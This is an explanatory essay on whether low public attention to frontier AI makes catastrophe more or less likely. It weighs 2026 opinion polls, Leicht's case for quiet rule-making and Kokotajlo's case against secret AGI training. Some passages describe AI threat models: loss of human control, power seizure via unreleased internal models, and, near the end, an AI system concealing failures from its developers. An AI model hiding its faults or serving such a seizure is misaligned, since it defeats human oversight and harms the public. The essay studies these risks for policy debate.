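# Does low public attention to frontier AI development make catastrophe more or less likely?

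## What public salience means and how much frontier AI has

Frontier AI consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that have not yet been released. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop frontier models. Public salience is the weight the public gives an issue compared with other issues. People who study AI policy disagree about whether frontier AI is safer with more or less of it. Some argue that low salience gives officials room to write precise rules and avoids panic and racing, while others argue that it removes the outsiders who would catch errors and restrain abuses of power.

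The disagreement matters because much of the work happens out of public view. A developer trains a model, tests it, and usually lets its own staff use it before customers can. This use inside the company, before or without a public release, is called internal deployment. OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, so for about seven months few people outside the company and its partners knew what the model could do. A model in internal deployment can already write the company's code, run experiments and help build its successor. It can also do damage there, and it gives the people who direct it abilities that rivals, officials and voters may know nothing about.

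The catastrophes considered here are mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, and the seizure of power by a small group using AI. Someone might cause mass death by using a model to design a pathogen, a task that once required help from a team of specialists. Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue aims nobody chose for them and that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. A group using AI to seize power would need fewer accomplices, because AI systems could do work that once required soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom might have refused. Outsiders can misuse a model mostly after its developer releases it or someone steals it. Loss of control and a seizure of power could both begin during internal deployment, so a public that watches only released products would not see them start.

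### Salience, opinion and openness

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, treats salience as an issue's place in the public's ranking of important problems. Rank matters because voters have limited attention and one vote each, so an issue that a voter cares about slightly less than five others will probably not decide how they vote.

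Public opinion on AI is separate from its salience. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults the same week, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). These opinions are lopsided, but they don't show that the people who hold them think about AI when they vote, or would give up anything else to get what they say they want.

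Salience is also easy to confuse with openness. Secrecy is deliberately keeping information from outsiders. Disclosure is making information available to them, whether or not anyone reads it. Outside scrutiny asks for more than disclosure: people who do not answer to the developer must examine its work and be able to object in public or to a regulator. A consultant who sees everything but has signed away the right to speak does not provide it, and neither does a published document that nobody opens. On the other hand, a few dozen academics, journalists and civil servants can provide it while the rest of the country thinks about petrol prices. So low public salience is compatible with close expert attention. (Whether officials act on what the experts find, when no voter is watching, is another matter, and much of the dispute turns on it.)

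Disclosure and public attention can therefore come apart in either direction.

| | Much of the public notices | The public ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 | Developers' system cards, the documents that report a new model's capabilities, tests and known risks |
| **Hidden** | The OpenAI board's detailed reasons for dismissing Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023 | GPT-4 between the end of its training in August 2022 and its announcement in March 2023 |

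The Altman case shows that secrecy does not always prevent public attention. The board explained his dismissal only briefly and vaguely, but newspapers around the world covered it for days, and readers relied on speculation. The cases in the right-hand column need different remedies. A developer could end the secrecy about an unreleased model by publishing something about it, but publishing more would do little to draw attention to documents that already go unread. Salience also requires more than noticing. Millions of people tried ChatGPT without ranking AI anywhere near the top of their concerns.

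### The question as a counterfactual

To ask whether low attention makes catastrophe more or less likely is to ask about a cause. Imagine two versions of the world on the same day, with the same models, computer chips, know-how and companies. In one, the public gives frontier AI little weight. In the other, the public gives it about as much weight as the cost of living. Write C for a catastrophe, S for the salience of frontier AI and T for the state of the technology on that day. The quantity in dispute is then

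P(C | do(S = high), T) − P(C | do(S = low), T)

where "do", a notation from the statistics of causation, means that someone sets the level of salience from outside and does not merely observe it. If the difference is positive, more attention raises the chance of catastrophe and quiet protects. If it is negative, quiet is part of the danger.

The "do" matters because simple comparisons over time would mislead. More capable models are more dangerous and also frighten more people, so attention and risk could rise together even if attention had no effect on risk, or reduced it. Accidents also raise attention. A decade of low attention and no disaster is poor evidence that low attention reduces risk if the models of that decade were too weak to cause a disaster.

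T is held fixed only at the start. Attention may change how fast developers go afterwards, and that change counts as part of attention's effect. The answer may also depend on where the extra attention comes from and what it focuses on. People who first hear of AI through a dispute over a local power line will want different things from people who first hear of it through a leaked safety test, although a pollster might record the same rise in salience for both.

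Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can directly measure how public attention affects the likelihood of one. The evidence has to concern the steps between attention and catastrophe, and attention could affect the risk through four main channels.

The most discussed effect of public attention is on the quality of oversight, meaning how well rules and their enforcement reduce the risk they target. Its three parts are accuracy, strength and speed. Public pressure may give legislators a reason to overrule a rich industry, but it may also produce clumsy regulation that misses the risk or makes it worse. Trippenbach and colleagues are optimistic about pressure, arguing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on low-salience issues. This fits what the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls quiet politics, where the public ignores an issue and organised business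 has the most influence.

Public attention also affects whether errors are caught. An employee who finds a fault has somewhere to take it if reporters and voters care. But a developer that expects an outcry over every admission may write down less and tell outsiders less.

Public attention could also affect the race between developers. Public alarm might discourage companies from rushing. Public excitement, or alarm about a foreign rival, might bring in money and government backing and make everyone go faster.

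The last channel is the concentration of power. A small group that means to use AI against everyone else depends on others not noticing in time, so public attention makes it less likely to succeed. But a frightened public might hand sweeping control over AI to a government or a single agency, and so create the concentration of power it feared.

A rise in attention would work through all four channels at once, and some could raise the risk of catastrophe while others lower it. For example, more attention could lead to better rules but also speed up the race. So even a solid finding about one channel does not show whether more attention would raise or lower the overall risk.

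### How much weight Americans gave AI in late 2026

The polls come from a busy news period, when Americans had at least as much reason as ever to think about AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes warnings from technology leaders, a White House meeting between President Trump and AI executives in late September, and Trump's announcement of an AI task force named the Super Intelligence Force. The midterm elections followed on November 3.

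AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on October 8–12. According to EconoTimes, 85% named the economy among the issues most important to their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% artificial intelligence. The 50-point gap between the economy and AI far exceeds the margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. Still, 35% is not negligible for an issue of this kind. The five percentages add up to 337, so the average respondent named more than three of these issues, and someone who put AI fifth counts towards the 35% as much as someone who put it first.

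Gallup polled registered voters on October 1–19 and used a stricter test, asking whether an issue was "extremely important" to their vote for Congress. EconoTimes reported that 30% said this about the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run their models, and 47% said it about the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading issues in Gallup's results. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% each for the economy and health care, apparently from the same survey, since the wording and the order match. If so, data centres trail the economy by only 20 points.

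A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults in the five days before the US midterm elections found that 42% of registered voters called limiting the construction of AI data centres very important or the most important issue (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). That is slightly more than the 38% who said the same of keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, a subject American politicians have discussed a great deal. But when voters had to choose the top issue for their vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration.

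Public attention to AI looks even lower when survey questions are open-ended. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Some 29% gave an economic answer and 9% named government ethics and reform. Fewer than 4% named AI, which put it below Pew's threshold for listing an answer separately.

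Politicians act on what they believe voters care about. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News, a publication that covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% picked AI and data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living and 74% for the economy.

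| Source of the figure | What respondents had to do | Result for AI or data centres | Result for the economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October–November (Lange) | Rate the importance of limiting data centres | 42% very or most important | None on the same scale |
| AP-NORC, October (EconoTimes) | Name issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | 85% |
| Gallup, October (EconoTimes, Khatib) | Say whether each issue is "extremely important" | 30% (data centres) | 50% |
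| Congressional staff, spring (Punchbowl News) | Pick voters' top three issues | 6% | 93% |
| Pew, July (Pew Research Center) | Name one issue in their own words | Under 4% | 29% |

### Why the levels differ so much

Most of the spread comes from how much each question makes issues compete. Respondents who rate issues one at a time can call them all important, but those who can pick only three, or only one, have to leave others out. AI does well when issues are rated separately, but almost nobody picks it when limited to one, as one would expect if many people rank it somewhere in the middle and few rank it first. The 6% from congressional staff does not prove that they are out of touch, because they were surveyed months earlier and could pick only three issues, while the adults in AP-NORC's poll could name more.

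The label at the top of the scale also affects the result. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. Khatib cites that poll but misquotes the label as "extremely important". When voters were offered "extremely important", about 50% chose it for the economy. Changing the adverb shifts the result by some thirty points, more than most of the changes over time that commentators discuss.

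Some poll questions cannot measure AI's salience because they don't offer it as an answer. In a February survey whose wording appears in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), likely voters had to choose the issue most important to their vote from the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. A pollster who omits an issue because it seems minor gets no result that could show otherwise.

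Survey answers also depend on how the question describes the danger. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) found that 85% in the same survey were at least somewhat concerned about the loss of human oversight. The shares who were very or extremely concerned were 41% and 58%, respectively. Any of these four figures could be reported as the share of Americans who worry about losing control of AI.

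Questions that make respondents choose between AI and other issues are therefore the most reliable measure of salience. Questions about concern are the least reliable, because they measure opinion without requiring respondents to compare AI with anything else.

### What the attention is about

Data centres attract the most visible political attention. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building one in their community and 21% supported it. ABC News reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. Local opponents tend to object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and they can oppose a data centre without knowing what the models inside it can do. Blocking data centres would still slow frontier AI, because developers need the computing power.

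The October ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll is the most useful on what people fear from AI itself, because the same respondents rated several dangers on the same scale. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Human extinction came last among these at 33%, about the same as the share who saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%).

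Pollsters ask about power less often than about jobs, but respondents rate it as a high concern when it is listed. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. reports that in a US study of sixteen concerns about AI, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the other thirteen. Fifty-five percent of participants were highly concerned about effects on society, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

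Many people also worry about how AI will affect children and relationships. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for public engagement with AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. It found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, compared with 57% for mass unemployment (*On the Razor's Edge*, 2025). About two-thirds of parents said they would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI.

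The polling record is most confused on loss of control. Campaigners have repeated a claim that Seismic found concern about it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Seismic's announcement of the survey does not list any such fall among its key findings. The survey took place once, in June 2025, so it could not show a two-year decline without an earlier poll for comparison, and the Verasight figures are a reason to check the wording of both questions. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic and who draw on the same survey, write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls. The claim might still rest on a comparison in the full report, but until someone produces it, the reported fall is no basis for an argument about public attention in either direction.

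Trippenbach and colleagues tried to explain why concern holds steady at 60% but moves almost nobody to act. They looked at internet searches, a measure of salience that does not depend on how a poll is worded. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a later statement by researchers and executives on the risk of extinction, and the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

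The same researchers then tested eighteen short messages in an online survey of 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used maximum difference scaling, in which respondents choose between messages instead of rating each one, so they can't call every message compelling. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person answered fifteen questions and so saw each message about three times on average. A message scores high if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

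Of the six themes, jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored very well and varied the least. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. In focus groups, however, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

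The order of the themes is probably right, and it fits the ABC News ratings a year later, where extinction was also last. But the paper's conclusion goes further than the result supports. Maximum difference scaling yields relative scores, so the lowest theme might still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. In the mental health group, one unpopular message about a chatbot that had served as a therapist pulled down the theme's average, and poor wording could have hurt existential risk in the same way. Respondents also chose between sentences on a screen and did not have to sign or attend anything.

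Trippenbach and colleagues also expect that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create demand for rules that reduce the catastrophic risks too. The test did not cover this step of the argument. It may happen, but a law on chatbots for teenagers can pass without covering internal deployment, and whether concern about nearby harms carries over to distant ones is an open empirical question.

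Neither American party has established itself as the one the public trusts on AI. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked whom people trusted to handle each of thirteen issues, 49% said neither party for AI, the highest share for any issue, compared with 29% for the economy. The attention AI gets therefore has no settled political direction yet, and an accident or a skilled campaign could give it one.

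### Other countries

Europeans also held strong opinions about AI while ranking it low among problems, at least in mid-2025. Seismic's survey covered Britain, France, Germany and Poland as well as the United States. Respondents ranked the use of AI as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but those who wanted more regulation of AI outnumbered those satisfied with the present rules by three to one.

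Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Eurobarometer survey, the European Union's regular opinion poll, in which over 60% of respondents viewed AI and robots at work positively and 84% wanted them carefully managed to protect privacy and openness. Attitudes differ more outside Europe. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys, finds that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. This does not show how important people there consider AI relative to other issues. But if attention rose in those countries, it might take the form of enthusiasm, and affect the race between developers in ways that American polls would not suggest.

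### AI in general and the work inside companies

By late 2026 the US public was no longer ignoring AI, and AI in general had become a moderately salient issue. A third of adults counted it among the issues that mattered to their vote, and two in five voters said something similar about limiting data centres, but almost nobody ranked AI first.

None of the results reported here comes from a question about frontier AI work inside companies, including unreleased models, what staff use them for, and who may direct them. The closest questions are more general. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, according to Labow, and 91% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll considered guardrails on AI important. Both figures measure opinions about a goal, which people can hold without having heard of internal deployment.

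The evidence that frontier work has low salience is indirect. Polls have found that people pay attention to things they can see or picture, such as a building site, a lost job or a child with a chatbot, but people rarely searched for the catastrophic risks even when those were in the news. The public hears far less about unreleased models, so it probably gives them little weight. Low salience therefore fairly describes frontier development before release, but not AI as a whole. A pollster could test the claim about frontier development with a single well-worded question.

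## The argument that quiet development leads to better rules

Some people who want strict rules for frontier AI would also like the public to pay little attention while officials write them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Once an issue becomes salient, policy follows the public mood and party interest more than technical merit.
2. Frontier AI safety needs precise rules.
3. Imprecise rules raise the risk of catastrophe and do not merely cost money.
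4. When the public pays little attention, officials and experts actually make good rules.

If all four steps hold, low public attention improves oversight and so makes catastrophe less likely. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Seductive Salience* (2026), though he doesn't number its steps. He predicts that when AI becomes a leading political issue, politicians will attach it to whatever they are already fighting about. An opponent of corporate power will present AI as more corporate power, and an opponent of the social media companies will present it as their next offence. How hard politicians push for rules will then depend on how well AI fits these older disputes and how angry voters are about them, neither of which has much to do with what the models can do. Leicht adds that many of AI's critics think it is a scam, so hostility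 to it could grow without any belief that it is dangerous.

### Issues that need attention and issues it harms

Leicht wants only some AI policy kept quiet. If AI puts many people out of work, large-scale redistribution will need public pressure, because legislators would never agree to it in private. On such issues Leicht advises campaigners to "ride the dragon", which means accepting that the issue will be prominent and trying to steer it. Leicht puts frontier safety and international treaties in a separate group, where a roughly right rule may do the opposite of what was intended and negotiators need room to compromise.

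Policy errors matter more for the second group of issues than for the first. A benefit for displaced workers that is 20% too generous still reaches the people it was meant for, but a safety rule aimed at the wrong models may protect nobody. Leicht thinks people who work on AI policy can keep the second group of issues quiet for some time. Politicians have little stake in a subject until they raise it, and political donors can encourage them to raise a different one.

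Some issues need precise policy but make no progress without public pressure, or will draw public attention whatever anyone does. Leicht admits that these are the hard cases, and frontier safety may be one of them. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election and warns that time to design it in advance is running out. If McGuire is right, the argument for quiet development only supports using the few remaining years to design policy well.

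### How alarm feeds on itself

A well-developed psychological theory supports the claim that public attention pulls policy away from technical merit. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. After a vivid event, a few people say in public that they are afraid. Others who know little about the risk treat this fear as evidence because that is easier than studying the risk themselves. Their own fear then becomes evidence for the next person, in a process called an informational cascade.

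A reputational cascade usually runs alongside it. People with doubts keep them private, or pretend to agree, because doubters look callous. Listeners can't reliably tell pretended alarm from real alarm, so the pretence frightens more people. Doubts drop out of public discussion, examples of the danger become even easier to recall, and fear grows without any new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and people who start one on purpose availability entrepreneurs.

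Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a disused canal where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 the local newspaper ran frightening stories about it, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours. The state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril". The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. Congress passed the Superfund law that year to clean up abandoned waste sites, and had allocated $13.6 billion to the work by 1994. Yet in 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that 6,000 samples of soil, air and water from Love Canal had shown no evidence of environmental contamination there. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the same money could have saved far more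 lives if the government had spent it on reducing other risks.

Incentives explain why the evidence had so little effect. Agreeing with the residents was safe for officials, but any who asked for more research risked looking indifferent to sick children. After Congress had acted, no single sceptic could gain much by reopening the question, so the policy stayed in place even after the evidence for it had weakened.

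The theory gives Leicht only limited support, though. Kuran and Sunstein say they picked their cases to illustrate the process, so the cases can't show how often public alarm leads to bad law. They also picked risks they consider small, and frontier AI may be a large one. They acknowledge that campaigns can do good by overcoming apathy, and that the same process can convince a society that a grave danger is trivial. The theory therefore predicts too little alarm as well as too much. If nobody respectable seems worried about an unreleased model, an engineer with doubts about its safety may keep them private for the same reason that doubters at Love Canal did.

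In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but reduced their likelihood of engaging in political action and their support for extreme petitions. An availability cascade should increase both. However, the messages were about the economy, not catastrophe, and an experiment can't easily reproduce the effect of people alarming one another for months.

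Policy has also not simply followed public opinion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected calls for a slowdown. Leicht could answer that party interest explains this, and that AI does not yet decide elections. But policy made with little public attention may not follow technical merit either, since organised business has most influence under those conditions. Showing that politics works badly when public attention is high is therefore not enough to support the first premise, which also needs evidence that it works better when attention is low.

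### Whether safety rules have to be precise

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay from September 2025, Leicht wants AI policy to be precise because the technology keeps changing. Leicht lists several things that affect which rules would work, including how competitive Chinese models are, how developers divide computing power between training and running models, and how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training or from later refinement. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could see from the number of road deaths what was working. Nobody can measure how far the risk of losing control of AI has fallen, so a movement's leaders would struggle to explain to supporters why last year's demand was a mistake.

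However, many useful rules are simple. Legislators can require developers to publish their safety tests, or protect employees who report dangers, without predicting how the next model will work. Leicht counts transparency and whistleblower protection as easy early wins and objects only that they are too modest to inspire a mass movement. Leicht may be right about that, but still accepts that some worthwhile safety rules don't need much precision.

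Public pressure could also create a regulator and leave the details to its experts, who could update the rules as models changed. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries. In every country a majority favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

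Leicht could reply that, in the same survey, respondents' demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought companies no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. An authority created out of concern about jobs might spend its money on employment and never examine internal deployment. Leicht points out that many policies would satisfy people who want AI regulated but would not make AI much safer.

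### How a clumsy rule could make catastrophe more likely

The argument for quiet development depends on bad rules being dangerous, because people worried about catastrophe could accept rules that only wasted money in exchange for some protection. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein 2005) gives a general reason to expect bad rules to be dangerous, which is that precautions create hazards of their own and the availability heuristic determines which hazards people notice.

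Air travel offers an example. When TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board, rumours of terrorism spread, although investigators found no sign of a bomb or missile. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures within 45 days of its creation. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the measures made flying slower and more expensive and so may have cost lives, because some travellers would drive instead, which is far more dangerous. They do not count any such deaths. (Their paper appeared two years before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which changed most people's view of what airport security was worth.)

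The closest parallel in AI is a rule that makes it hard to release a model but leaves the developer free to use it in-house. Leicht expects most heavy-handed rules to have this effect. Customers and independent researchers would no longer find the model's faults, and voters and officials would have less influence over a system they could not see. The public might even celebrate because a dangerous model had apparently been kept off the market. But the rule would have moved the work inside the company, where loss of control or a seizure of power could begin unseen.

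This route is plausible, but it depends on how legislators draft the rule. If the law applies when a developer trains a model or first uses it internally, holding back the release doesn't avoid the law. Developers also need income from customers to pay for computing power, which limits how much they can hold back. Keeping a model in-house also reduces the danger of misuse by outsiders.

Strict rules in one country could also push frontier work abroad or let foreign rivals take the lead, and the new leaders might be less careful. According to Hendrix, President Trump rejected a slowdown for a similar reason, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". The size of the effect depends on how easily developers can move, and their data centres and specialist staff are hard to relocate. Foreign rivals would also still need advanced chips.

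A rule can also become outdated. Leicht gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The threshold made sense when more training was the main way to make a model more capable. Developers have since learned to improve answers by letting a model compute for longer after it receives a question, so a model below the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it. An outdated rule becomes harmful if inspectors spend their time on the wrong models or if officials believe they have dealt with the problem.

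But experts chose that number, and no public movement campaigned for it. Technical rules go out of date because the technology changes, whether or not the public is paying attention. Leicht's better point is that a small group of specialists can drop a demand within weeks, whereas a movement that has spent years asking for one thing may see changing it as betrayal.

A bad rule might also discredit later ones. If a government stops a popular product over a danger that never appears, voters may distrust the next warning, even if it is correct and comes from different people. But this part of the argument for quiet is in tension with the psychology it relies on, because Superfund did not provoke a revolt against environmental law. Fear of waste sites lasted, and Congress kept paying. If cascades usually produce bad laws that survive, the main worry should be years of wasted effort, not a backlash.

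### Whether good rules get made in quiet

Leicht thinks a quiet compromise is achievable because well-funded policy organisations are producing good ideas, some officials are willing to use them, and specialists in industry and in the safety movement still agree on a good deal. He rejects the comparison with the campaign against tobacco, where small charities faced a hostile industry and won only after the public joined in.

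Many advocates of regulation reply that AI companies will accept no serious compromise until voters force them to. The industry has prepared for a political fight. Leading the Future is a network of political fundraising committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. It reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

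Leicht accepts that companies' resistance gives advocates a rational motive to rouse the public. He replies that settling early is in the companies' own interest. If they block moderate rules now, they may enjoy a few months without regulation and then face much harsher rules from populists who don't mind destroying the industry.

This answer works only if companies expect public anger and doubt that they can defeat it, since otherwise they have no reason to compromise. If everyone took Leicht's advice and kept frontier safety out of politics, the threat of public anger would fade, and so would the reason to compromise. Even with a credible threat, each company might leave the concessions to its rivals, or gamble that the anger will fall on someone else.

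Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits expert lobbying with some successes, including parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Experts can get good rules written without much public attention, but rules that few voters have heard of have few defenders when a government decides to weaken or repeal them.

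### Which premise matters most

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Compare every outcome with having no new rule. Let a be the amount by which a precise rule lowers the risk of catastrophe, and b the amount by which a clumsy rule raises it. Quiet politics produces a precise rule with probability q and otherwise produces nothing. Under high salience, legislators pass some rule with probability r, and it is precise with probability p. Quiet then gives better results when

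q·a > r·[p·a − (1 − p)·b]

This example uses invented values of r = 0.5 and p = 0.4. If a clumsy rule does as much harm as a precise one does good (a = b = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1, so quiet development is better even if it never produces a rule. If clumsy rules only cost money (b = 0), the right-hand side is 0.2, and quiet development is better only if it produces a good rule more than 20% of the time.

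The argument therefore depends most on the claim that clumsy rules raise the risk of catastrophe, which is also the claim with the least evidence. Leicht takes one sentence to list the ways bad rules could increase the danger and cites no AI law that has done so. The existing laws are too recent to show such an effect. Without that claim, the argument depends on whether quiet politics produces good rules more often than noisy politics does, and the record on that is mixed. The model is also biased toward quiet, because it assumes that experts never write clumsy rules and leaves out what an alert public can prevent.

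### The case for mass campaigns

Leicht concedes that broad public opposition helped to defeat proposals to stop American states from regulating AI. Everyone from musicians to people worried about extinction could oppose the same proposal without agreeing on an alternative. He takes this as a sign that broad coalitions can block laws but can't write them. The power to block is still valuable, because an organised public could use it to stop laws that would remove oversight and to defend good rules written by experts against repeal.

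Supporters of a mass movement also doubt that silence keeps an issue out of politics. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and organised groups will shape what it does. Safety specialists who stay away leave the subject to industry lobbyists and to populists with other priorities. McCoy thinks these specialists can never match the industry's money and influence on their own, so they need allies who care about jobs, surveillance and children. On this view, the concern that Leicht calls a distraction also supplies the votes they need.

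Another argument is that campaigners have hardly tried telling people about the risks. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of the extinction risks, while policy organisations act as if these people had heard of them and needed persuading. If so, the organisations have spent years on careful positioning when they needed to inform people. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that many specialists underestimate how well ordinary people can understand complicated subjects.

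Disruptive protest can also help moderate groups. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked its methods, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to the issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Leicht replies that radicals help moderates only when people can tell the two apart, and that AI safety groups often share funders. He also fears that if politicians discover a paid campaign behind some of the public's concern, they will dismiss the rest as fake, including the genuine opposition that has already proved useful.

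The more dangerous people think the present course is, the stronger their case for campaigning. Leicht describes raising public attention as a bet that makes outcomes more variable, and accepts that people who expect disaster may reasonably take it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, and a public campaign is equally likely to lower it to 40% or raise it to 90%. The average falls to 65%, so the campaign is worth running. If the chance starts at 5% and the campaign is equally likely to move it to 2% or 15%, the average rises to 8.5%. Two people who agree about how politics works can therefore disagree about campaigning because they start with different estimates of the risk.

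The campaigners' case is weakest on how public anger would lead to useful law, since allies who join over data centres or jobs may settle for rules on those alone. Battiston and colleagues also found that political messages about AI reduce people's engagement, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for mass protests. Transformer reported that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

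### The democratic cost

Leicht's plan would delay the public's say over a technology that could affect everyone, and he writes that this troubles him. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, and voters can then judge the result. He asks for a quiet period until at least the next presidential election and expects the public to have its say afterwards.

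Representative government deals with most technical subjects this way, but voters can judge only what they know about. Leicht also recommends using political money to stop candidates from raising frontier safety. If nobody raises the subject during an election, voters have little chance to judge how officials handled it.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) raise a further objection in *Fear of Democracy*, which criticises Sunstein's later proposal to leave risk to insulated experts. They argue that how much danger to accept, and who should bear it, are partly questions of value, on which a specialist's vote should count no more than anyone else's. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that such judgments belong to democratic debate, and that experts should get deference only on the facts. A quiet negotiation over frontier AI would settle questions of value along with questions of fact, including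 how much risk of mass death is worth accepting for faster progress.

Leicht's answer also assumes that voters can still correct a mistake later. That assumption is reasonable for a badly designed tax or a weak testing rule. But if a small group used an unreleased model to seize power while public attention was low, the next election might come too late to remove them.

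## The argument that quiet development removes a check on error and power

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the best-known case against quiet development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He fears that voters might learn of a seizure of power too late, and he argues that a few people working in private will misjudge whether their own systems are safe. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at all mental work, and he thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the end of the decade.

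His argument, published in April 2025, runs as follows:

1. The strongest systems will exist inside a company for months before the public hears of them.
2. The company's leaders will want to keep them quiet for longer still.
3. A few dozen people will therefore judge whether the systems are safe, and a similarly small group will decide which of their worries to take seriously.
4. In a hurried project, these people will probably miss some failure that the system itself conceals.
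5. If the system turns out to be safe after all, the group that commands it will have power that nobody outside can check.

An AI system that ignores its makers' intentions threatens everyone, but one that follows them faithfully is also bad because it makes its makers extremely powerful. So even readers who trust the engineers completely have to address the concern about power.

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. He expected leaders to lengthen this delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. The managers of the atomic bomb project hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding. If AI systems did the research themselves, there would also be fewer employees who could tell outsiders about it.

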